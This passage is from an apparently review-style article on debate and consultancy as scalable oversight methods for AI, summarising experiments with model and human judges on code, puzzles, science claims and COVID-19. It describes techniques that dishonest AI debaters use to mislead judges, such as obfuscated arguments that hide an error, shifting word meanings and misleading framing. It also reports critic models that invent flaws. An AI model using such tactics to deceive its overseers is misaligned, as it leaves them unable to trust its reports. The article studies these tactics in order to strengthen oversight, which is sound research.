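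The result is weak evidence in favour of debate with shared information. The experiment used one judge and one type of problem, and the paper describes it as small and demonstrative. The paper scores the judge's stated probabilities, using squared error instead of logarithms to avoid infinite penalties. A judge can improve this score without correcting any mistakes, by becoming more confident in answers it already had right. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy, which wouldn't reflect that improvement, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to.

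Both studies prompted models to argue honestly or dishonestly and measured how the judge responded. They also assume, as Sudhir and colleagues state explicitly, that a model prompted to lie argues like one that has learned to deceive. It is not known whether this is true.

### Discussion without a judge, and the cost of extra answers

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a different setup in which several equally capable models, none with a hidden text, discuss a question and settle on an answer without a judge. Du, Li and colleagues used this to improve mathematical reasoning and factual accuracy in *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate* (2023). Huang, Chen and colleagues then compared discussion with a majority vote among the same number of separate answers in *Large language models cannot self-correct reasoning yet* (2023). According to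 the summary by Kenton and colleagues, discussion did no better on reasoning tasks, so the earlier improvement may not show that discussion helps on its own. The effects of discussion and voting are easy to confuse because many discussion systems include a vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes majority voting as one of the most straightforward ways to combine the models' outputs, and some systems use it when the discussion ends without agreement.

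*Debate or Vote* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation for the result. It models each participant as having a belief about the answer and updating it after seeing what the others say. Under the paper's assumptions, the belief in the correct answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected value after the next step equals its current value. A model that gives the correct answer a 60% chance before a round will, on average, still give it 60% afterwards, though any particular discussion may raise or lower that figure. Discussion therefore doesn't, on average, bring the group closer to the truth, and most of the benefit comes from the vote. The paper also considers a more general case in which beliefs do drift on average. The martingale result doesn't directly apply to debate before a judge, where the participants have opposite goals and a third party decides.

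The lesson about counting answers still applies. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent across attempts. With no exchange of arguments, a majority of three attempts is right about 65% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a majority of nine 73%. If an experiment compared a nine-answer discussion with a single answer, the whole 13-point gain from voting would look like an effect of discussion. Real errors are correlated, so the actual improvement is usually smaller, and voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong.

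Pooling also improves people's verdicts. When Khan and colleagues combined several human verdicts on each question about a hidden story, the accuracy of debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%, depending on how they combined them. That gain is about as large as the difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy in the same experiment.

Debate before a judge uses a lot of computation. In the main tests of Kenton and colleagues, two debaters each wrote four drafts in each of three rounds, so the strongest model available produced 24 drafts before the judge gave a verdict. In direct answering, the judge only stated an answer. By default it wrote out no reasoning of its own, so the debate was the only worked reasoning it had. To show that opposition itself helps, an experiment should let the lone judge reason at similar length, or answer many times and take a vote.

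A vote among copies of the stronger model would be a good control for accuracy, and it might well beat the debate, since Gemini 1.5 Pro alone chose the correct answer on 84% of the closed questions. But it would be a poor substitute for oversight, because if the copies share a mistake or a reason to mislead, they will agree on the wrong answer, and a developer who counts their votes will have no way of noticing.

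## Critics of visible answers in code, logic and mathematics

A developer training a model usually has one answer from it and must decide whether to reward that answer. Proposer-critic debate fits this situation because a second model reviews a single answer, and then a judge who can see the problem rules on it.

In *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in model-written programs, though the critics sometimes reported flaws that weren't there. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. Debate improved the judge's verdicts by about 7 to 16 points for three combinations of models and made no detectable difference for two others.

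### The procedure and its baselines

Each debate has four steps:

1. The proposer reads the problem and writes an answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the answer, works through them, and agrees or disagrees. It can't switch sides later.
3. The proposer and critic write two rounds of simultaneous speeches.
4. The judge reads everything and rules on the proposer's answer.

Nobody sees the tests or answer key that determine whether the answer is right. The critic opposes the answer only if it thinks the answer is wrong, unlike the second debater in Kenton and colleagues' open debate, which opposes the first debater's answer either way.

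The same judge also ruled on the same problems in three conditions that gave it less to read. In the first, it saw only the problem and the answer, which is the closest match to ordinary grading by a model. In the second, open consultancy, it also read the proposer's defence of the answer. In the third, it saw the answer and the critic's first statement, but no later speeches.

The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests. They also used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids related by an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

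### Macro-F1

Most of the proposers' answers were correct, so a judge could score well by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which weighs a judge's handling of right answers and of wrong answers equally. For each of the two classes, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. In the score for correct answers, a hit is a correct answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a miss is a correct answer that it rejects. In the score for wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct answer that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that it accepts.

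Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge who accepts all of them is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 140 ÷ 170 = 0.82 on correct answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A second judge accepts 50 of the 70 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. It is also right 70% of the time, but unlike the first judge, it would be useful for training. Its F1 is 100 ÷ 130 = 0.77 on correct answers and 40 ÷ 70 = 0.57 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.67.

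### Results for the five pairings

The table gives macro-F1 from a follow-up forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?* A model's solve rate is how often it finds a correct answer by itself. The number before "B" in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates (debater, judge) | Answer only | Open consultancy | First critique only | Full debate |
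|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

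In the first three rows, full debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points (p < 0.01 for each) and beat the judge who saw only the answer by 15 to 19 points. The second comparison matters more, because that judge already had the whole problem and nobody was trying to persuade it.

The size of these gains is uncertain. With only about 120 puzzles, the 95% interval for the Opus pairing runs from 6 to 26 points. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The researchers originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own check. When they removed those instructions, consultancy improved, debate barely changed, and the gap fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, which they treat as the safer estimate. In the last two rows, the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about 3 to 5 points.

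### Wrong answers accepted

For training, the worst mistake a judge can make is to accept a wrong answer, because this rewards bad reasoning. Going from consultancy to debate cut these false acceptances by between 7.3 and 10.0 percentage points for the three pairings that improved. Those figures are shares of all answers, including the correct ones. Dividing by the number of wrong answers shows how much got past the judge:

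| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Open consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 49% | 22% |
| Opus 4.5 | 41% | 70% | 47% |

(The Gemini row is approximate, because its consultancy runs didn't always start from the same answers.)

Debate roughly halved the errors for two of the judges, but all three still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong answers. For Opus 4.5, most of the apparent improvement came from reversing the harm done by consultancy, where the proposer's defence had persuaded the judge to accept many wrong answers. With debate, it accepted about as many wrong answers as when it saw only the answer. The critic also helped Opus 4.5 accept correct answers. Without any arguments, the judge rejected about a third of them, often because it had worked out a slightly wrong rule for the puzzle. After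 debate, it rejected almost none.

### The two proposed conditions

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions both hold. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarize them as testimony.

In one programming example, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below *n*, the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. When Qwen3.5-35B judged the answer without a critic, it reran the sample cases from the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the lower bound, the judge rederived it and tried a new case with three nodes and a total of 3. The smallest possible total for three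 nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program.

In the other example, the critic correctly told the judge, gpt-oss-20B, that a program failed when the input was 0, although the critic misreported what the program would print. The judge drew up a table of test cases, wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To measure how often judges checked, the researchers had Claude Opus review the transcripts. It counted a verdict as checked if the judge did its own work, such as tracing the code or rederiving the rule. The next table gives the rates for correct verdicts. The critics' macro-F1 scores are derived from the shares of right and wrong calls in the paper.

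| Judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer only | Gain from first critique | Verdicts checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | +18.5 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | +17.7 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | +14.0 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | −1.6 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | +2.3 | 67% → 53% |

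The first condition separates the pairings where debate succeeded from the two where it failed. Every debater was better at judging answers than at producing them, so that difference, though a more obvious candidate, does not separate the two groups.

But the first condition would also predict these results if the judges did no checking. A judge who repeated the critic's vote would get the critic's score, gaining about 20, 18 and 12 points in the first three rows. The actual gains were 18.5, 17.7 and 14.0. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's vote was right on 89.4% of the programs, while the judge was right on 87.9% after reading the whole debate. So the evidence that judges evaluated the arguments comes almost entirely from the checking rates.

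A single model reviewer produced those rates with no human check, and it belongs to the same model family as one of the judges it reviewed. For code, it read only about 20 transcripts of each type of outcome. The fall from 82% to 31% is still too large to dismiss on those grounds. It is harder to tell whether a judge that traces the code would have reached a different verdict without the critic's vote.

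Elasky and colleagues are more doubtful in the June post, where they write that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's better classification, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping". Their figures suggest that the judge followed the critic only in part. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, whereas a judge that only copied the critic would have scored 1 and 0. The questions the critic gets wrong are also harder, which would lower the judge's recall even if it ignored the critic. The most direct test would have been to give the judge the critic's vote without its reasons, but none of the experiment's conditions did this.

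### Critics that invent flaws

A judge who defers to the critic repeats the critic's mistakes. In most of these mistakes, the critic missed a flaw. Critics objected to a correct answer in fewer than 2% of cases on puzzles and in 3% to 11% of cases on code.

In one programming debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updated a counter, and claimed that the output was wrong. The proposer pointed out the missing line, but the critic repeated the same trace. Elasky and colleagues think such fabrications are more common with code because a false trace looks plausible to a judge who doesn't run the program. With a puzzle, the judge can check a false rule against several worked examples. Letting the judge run the code would presumably solve much of this problem, and perhaps reduce the need for a critic.

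Judges also invented flaws. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but Qwen3.5-35B rejected it over a bug that a line of the code already prevented. The instruction to build an independent counterexample seems to have encouraged this, so the researchers tried the simpler prompt.

### One critique, and a stronger judge

The critic's first statement gave nearly all the benefit. For the three pairings that improved, verdicts after the first critique and after the full debate agreed on 94% to 99% of problems, and the small differences in macro-F1 were not significant. Stopping after the first critique roughly halved the cost, to an estimated 76 cents a puzzle instead of $1.55 for the Opus pairing.

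Replying may still be useful. The critic has read the answer before it writes, so its first statement is already a reply, as one of the researchers explained under the June post. The later exchanges added nothing, but they might still matter in training, which this experiment didn't include.

Giving the judge more text from the proposer's side did not replace a critic. The researchers added a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate answer. On code, the larger Qwen pairing showed no significant change, and the smaller one did 5.6 points worse.

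A better judge, on the other hand, removed most of the need for the critic. The researchers took the same Qwen transcripts and had Qwen3.5-122B judge them, so that judge and critic were the same model:

| Judge and prompt | Open consultancy | Full debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
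| 122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The debate scores hardly changed, while the consultancy scores rose towards them. The theory of usable information predicts this, since an argument can't add information the judge could already work out. The result also suggests that the critic's ability limits scores to about 0.85 here, whichever model judges.

### Why five pairings don't make a rule

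The two conditions always held together or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether both are needed. They also coincided with other differences, any of which could be the real cause. The three pairings that improved were the most capable ones and included both puzzle pairings, and the puzzles were much harder for the judges than the programming problems.

With only five pairings, a measure could fit the results by chance. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and the researchers considered several measures, which makes a chance fit more likely. They call the condition a hypothesis and say that five pairings don't establish a law. In every pairing, the judge and critic came from the same model family. A commenter on the June post noted that such models may understand each other unusually well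 or may overlook the same errors. The researchers thought the second more likely and promised to test mixed pairings.

The mathematics results added in June are a partial test on new material. The May paper left out mathematics because a final number is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is sound. In one pilot debate, the proposer answered 300 to a problem about sharing candy, and the critic called the derivation sound, but the official answer was different. In another, the final answer was correct, but the critic had accepted the crucial step without proof. For the June post, the researchers corrected many of the labels in one of their three problem sets and reported macro-F1 on more than 700 problems for each pairing.

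| Debater and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | First critique only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two rows as successes because debate beat open consultancy, which brings the total to five of the eight combinations of models and subject. But consultancy lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points compared with the answer alone. For gpt-oss, debate only brought the judge's score back to its level with the answer alone. The larger Qwen pairing was the only one that did better with a critic than with the answer alone, by 5 to 7 points.

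### The weaker results of February

Elasky and Nakasako, who co-wrote the May paper, had published mostly negative results three months earlier. They used smaller models, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. The tasks were everyday programming problems from a cleaned version of the BigCodeBench benchmark, and puzzles from the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. Judges who saw only the answers, with no speeches, did as well or better in nearly every condition.

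The worst failures came when two proposers each defended their own program and the judge could accept both, one or neither. When both GPT-5-mini programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 62% accurate after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako blamed credulous judges, who took two confident debaters answering each other's objections as a sign that one of them must be right.

Another explanation in the May paper is that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates including both endpoints, which gives ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. If a judge accepts a sound program that a faulty test rejects, the experiment records a false acceptance. Faulty tests may account for some of the errors, but they don't explain why debate produced so many more than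 consultancy did on the same problems, which credulity explains better.

The researchers dropped the two-proposer format because they realized that debaters scored only on their own answers have no reason to engage with each other. Debate beat consultancy only once in February, by 80.1% accuracy to 75.0%, in the single-proposer format on puzzles when GPT-5-mini wrote four versions of each speech and submitted the best. With one version of each speech, consultancy had led 78.0% to 72.6%.

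### A second grader or an adversary

Commenting on the June post, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary. The set-up looked to him like a "scaffolded grader", meaning a grading system with an extra model call. He thought oversight research should test the adversarial case.

Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate is not adversarial but replied that it could still work as a training game. When the critic and proposer disagree, one would be rewarded and the other penalized. When they agree, both would be penalized if they were wrong and would otherwise receive nothing. The researchers plan to train models on this game and on the traditional zero-sum one.

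The objection is strong, because when a critic is free to agree, the judge can learn from whether it does. In the larger Qwen pairing, the answer was wrong in 85% of the cases where the critic disagreed and right in 91% of the cases where it agreed. A judge could do very well by relying on that alone, without following the argument. An opponent assigned to attack every answer always disagrees, so its disagreement is no evidence, and the judge has to rely on the quality of the objection. The May results therefore show that a weak judge benefits from a stronger model's honest second opinion, but not that it can decide correctly between a truthful model and one that is trying to win.

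The same commenter questioned the use of macro-F1, which can be higher merely because a judge's verdicts are more balanced. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts at random half the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts at random 90% of the time has about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges accept more answers, so this effect alone could have produced the gap between debate and consultancy. The reply to this objection was convincing, because random judges with the acceptance rates of the larger Qwen pairing would differ by only about one point, compared with the measured 14. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pairing and by about 11 points for each of the two puzzle pairings.

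### Letting the debaters change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further and let both models change their answers. Two strong models first answer a question independently. Each then reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict, says which model has the better case on each, and either keeps its own answer or adopts the other model's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weak judge makes the final decision.

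The test used multiple-choice questions at graduate level and beyond, with no source text. The judge, GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, saw the question, all the options and what the two models had written. The researchers kept only the 620 cases in which the models initially disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates used for comparison, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds.

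| Who answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate consultants, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models, first answer | 64.6% |

With debate, the judge scored 49.2%, about the same as the 50% expected from random guessing, since one of the two defended answers was always correct. This was much higher than the judge's score alone because the debates narrowed the options to two. On average, they did not help the judge choose between those two.

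The selection of questions explains a good deal of this result. The questions were hard ones that had divided two strong models, and the debater on the wrong side had reached its answer sincerely. In most earlier experiments, the experimenter assigned one debater a wrong answer, which the debater might know to be wrong and defend badly. Hidden information can't explain the result, since the judges saw everything the debaters saw. The judges were also very weak. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, accuracy after debate averaged only 38%, so the arguments often led judges away from the right answer. Judges did better with two separate consultants, so the exchange between debaters may itself have done some harm, but the instructions to the judge also differed.

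The 62.1% score measures how often the two models agreed on the correct answer, with the judge adding almost nothing. They reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Always taking the stronger model's first answer would have scored slightly higher, but an overseer wouldn't know in advance which model was stronger. The agreement method's advantage over debate doesn't depend on one model being stronger, since it held in 11 of 12 conditions after the researchers balanced the sample so that each model was right about half the time. With more capable judges, however, debate was about three points ahead.

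Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume that the models are honest and reason reliably. Without that assumption, their protocol would do little to protect the judge, who would hear a single agreed answer and no objection to it.

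## Human judges who see the same question but lack the expertise

In the experiments without a hidden text, most judges were models that had learned many of the same facts as the debaters. A person judging a question outside their field usually knows much less than the debaters, even when they all see the same question.

### Ten little-known technologies

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports 507 judgments by people recruited online. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn and no source text. In the main debate condition, each participant chose a statement, read one debate about it and chose again. Another group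 questioned a single consultant instead.

| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

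The overall gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correcting for multiple tests). Consultancy produced no gain, but it raised the judges' average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The researchers wanted about half the judges to be people who already held a false general belief. They first asked each participant to choose between two broad statements, for example that humans have developed supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They grouped participants by their answers and, if one group was too large, randomly dropped some of its members. The false specific statements fit the false general belief, so the initial accuracy of judges who held that belief was far below the 50% expected from guessing.

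The results suggest that debate did more than confuse judges into guessing at random. The improvement among judges who started at 20% accuracy is weak evidence of this, because random guessing would have raised them to 50% and they reached only 44%. But random guessing would also have lowered the accuracy of judges with a true general belief, and theirs rose. It would have spoiled right answers at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones, whereas debate corrected 35% of the wrong answers and spoiled 11% of the right ones. Consultancy corrected 41% and spoiled 44%, about what one would expect from listening to an adviser who is wrong half the time.

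The size of the gain is less certain. The debate group started unusually low, at 41.3%, while the other four groups in the study all started between 50% and 52%. Two of those groups also read a debate and answered alone before discussing the question with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither rise was significant by itself. Across the three groups, the 324 judges' accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is a better estimate of the gain than sixteen.

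Discussing the debate in small groups afterward didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% while confidence rose by five points. Voting looked better. When the researchers combined individual answers into groups of three, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Part of that gain comes from the voting itself, which lowered the starting score and raised the final one.

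### Did people reason better or just start lower?

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. The table shows models that gave their own opinion, without being told what to believe. The last two columns are derived from the answer changes the researchers report.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, three groups together | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
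| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 43% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant.

The human judges were not obviously better than the models at weighing arguments, and they gave up right answers more often than any model in the table. They gained because they had so many wrong answers to correct. If *p* is a judge's accuracy before the debate, *c* the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

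change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *ps*

The change is positive only when *p* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *s*), which is about 69% with the human rates. A judge who responded to debates as these people did, but started at 85%, would have lost about eight points, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

One weakness of the calculation is that the rates probably depend on the starting point. Many of the people's right answers were presumably guesses, which people give up easily, and the questions a strong model gets wrong are likely to be harder. So the figures don't prove that people and models weigh arguments equally well, but a difference in reasoning isn't needed to explain why people gained and most models didn't.

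The researchers tried to lower the models' starting scores by instructing them to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then began at 13% and fell to 8% after debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. People with false beliefs rose from 20% to 44%. Their larger gain may not mean that people are more open to correction, because the models still had the relevant facts from training. The instructions also told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that stayed wrong may have just been following the first instruction.

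Smaller models had a different problem, which was that they tended to favor whichever side argued first. When not instructed to hold any belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time if the true side's argument came first and 42% if it came second. Gemma-3-4B was right 68% and 27% of the time. Both models had scored above 70% without a debate, so their errors came mostly from misreading the debate rather than from not knowing the subject.

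The human judges mainly lacked facts. In the debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, the honest debater mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Anyone who remembers or believes this can reject the claim that such aircraft never worked. In all ten topics, the true general belief was that scientists or engineers had achieved something or were making progress on it, and the false one denied this. The honest debater could therefore name an example, which the opponent had to explain away. Debate may help less on questions where the truth is that something doesn't exist. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having specialists check them.

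In a further test, people read a debate on one pair of statements and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question, but chance could explain the difference. If the effect is real, the debates may have taught people a general fact, such as the existence of Concorde, that they could use on related questions.

### Strong opinions about COVID-19

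In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They screened 650 people and recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that scientific articles supported or contradicted. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and judges could question them between rounds. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

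| Judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

This isn't quite a shared-information experiment, because the researchers gave the debaters reference sources to cite. The judges lacked those documents as well as background knowledge, so some of debate's benefit could have come from the documents, as in the story experiments.

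The two groups of judges began with nearly the same accuracy, so their general views on the pandemic did little to predict whether they would get a specific claim right. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by seven points. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among mainstream judges, at 15 points, but about half of that gap arose because consultants made those judges less accurate.

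A judge's confidence in a particular answer mattered more than the judge's general outlook. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. A similar pattern appeared in the experiment on little-known technologies, but it was too weak to rule out chance.

Overall, the paper's figures imply that debate corrected about 45% of wrong answers and made 15% of right ones wrong. At those rates, debate improves accuracy only for judges who start below about 75%, and these judges started at 63%. The similarity to the other experiment suggests that strong opinions about a subject don't make debate useless, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

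In consultancy, where judges heard only one side, they could distinguish good cases from bad ones to some extent. When a consultant correctly contradicted a judge's first answer, 75% of judges ended up with the right answer, but when the consultant was wrong to contradict it, 51% gave up a right answer.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so even after debate judges did only slightly better than that.

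Both experiments compare a person's second answer with their first. A session on COVID-19 took about 11 minutes, and people might improve just by thinking about a claim for that long. The consultancy groups don't rule this out, because a misleading consultant could have cancelled the benefit of extra thought. A group that reconsidered its answers without help would have been a clearer baseline.

### When the evaluator already trusts the model

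An evaluator may also have a prior belief about the adviser, which in practice may be that the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how this belief affects people who can look things up. They asked 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were usually correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

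People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74% (p = 0.19). GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every one of its answers and did no research would have done slightly better than either group.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support for it. Finding nothing is weak evidence if the search was unlikely to succeed, as with Alice's failure to factor 8051, and the searches here were often unlikely to succeed. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

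The participants could look up almost any fact, but they lacked the expertise to know which facts deserved attention and, to a lesser extent, how to reason from them. A debate opponent could help with both by stating the strongest objection.

The main experiment had no opponent, but an earlier pilot came closer to a debate. In it, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5, and half of them also read one short argument for each answer. These readers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues don't count this as an advantage for debate. The pilot was a weak test of debate because nobody replied to the opposing argument and everyone was also talking to the model.

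They also reanalysed conversations from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model beat both unassisted people and the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests some participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy raises accuracy, but it doesn't protect people when the model is wrong about something they don't know.

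For this reason, Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten it. The experiments on technology and COVID-19 don't provide such a test, because their consultants argued for assigned answers. In the technology experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered 85% of the questions correctly by itself. If the judges had adopted its answers, they would have scored far above the 59% they reached after reading debates.

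Assigning sides at random prevents such deference, but proposer-critic debate loses this protection because the judge knows which answer the first model gave.

### Physics problems and arguments with a hidden flaw

In 2019 and 2020, Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues tested debate with human debaters and judges, using physics puzzles about icebergs, circular train tracks, a ball on a string and similar subjects. The puzzles have clear answers and are easy for experts, but they confuse most people. One expert argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. The judges saw the whole problem, so their disadvantage was almost entirely in reasoning.

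Free discussion worked badly, even with capable and motivated judges. The dishonest debater could avoid a difficult question by calling it ambiguous and asking another. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also frame the problem misleadingly and then fill in that framing with true statements, which made it hard to say where the argument went wrong.

The researchers responded by giving the debates more structure. The debaters stated their answers at the same time, supported them with a few smaller claims and objected to each other's claims. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which the debaters broke down in the same way. After a fixed number of steps, the judge decided the last dispute instead of the whole problem.

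This let debaters exploit ambiguous words. Suppose a debater says there are five primes between 0 and 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 when asked about 0 to 5, and 5 and 7 when asked about 5 to 10. Each list is defensible, but the debater has changed the meaning of "between" and counted 5 twice. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent. That copy can't tell which meaning will be convenient later, so it can't adjust its answer. Human debaters worked in teams of two to imitate this.

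Barnes and Christiano then found a problem they couldn't fix, which they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could split the case for a wrong answer into many plausible steps and place the error so that nobody could easily tell which step contained it. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false from solving the problem another way, but could only say that some step must be wrong. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge had no good way to tell the two situations apart.

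Checking a few steps hardly helps. Suppose an argument either is sound or has one error somewhere in 100 steps, and the judge thinks the two equally likely. If the judge checks five steps at random, the chance of finding an error that exists is 5%. After finding nothing wrong, the judge's confidence that the argument is sound should be

1 ÷ (2 − 0.05) = 51%

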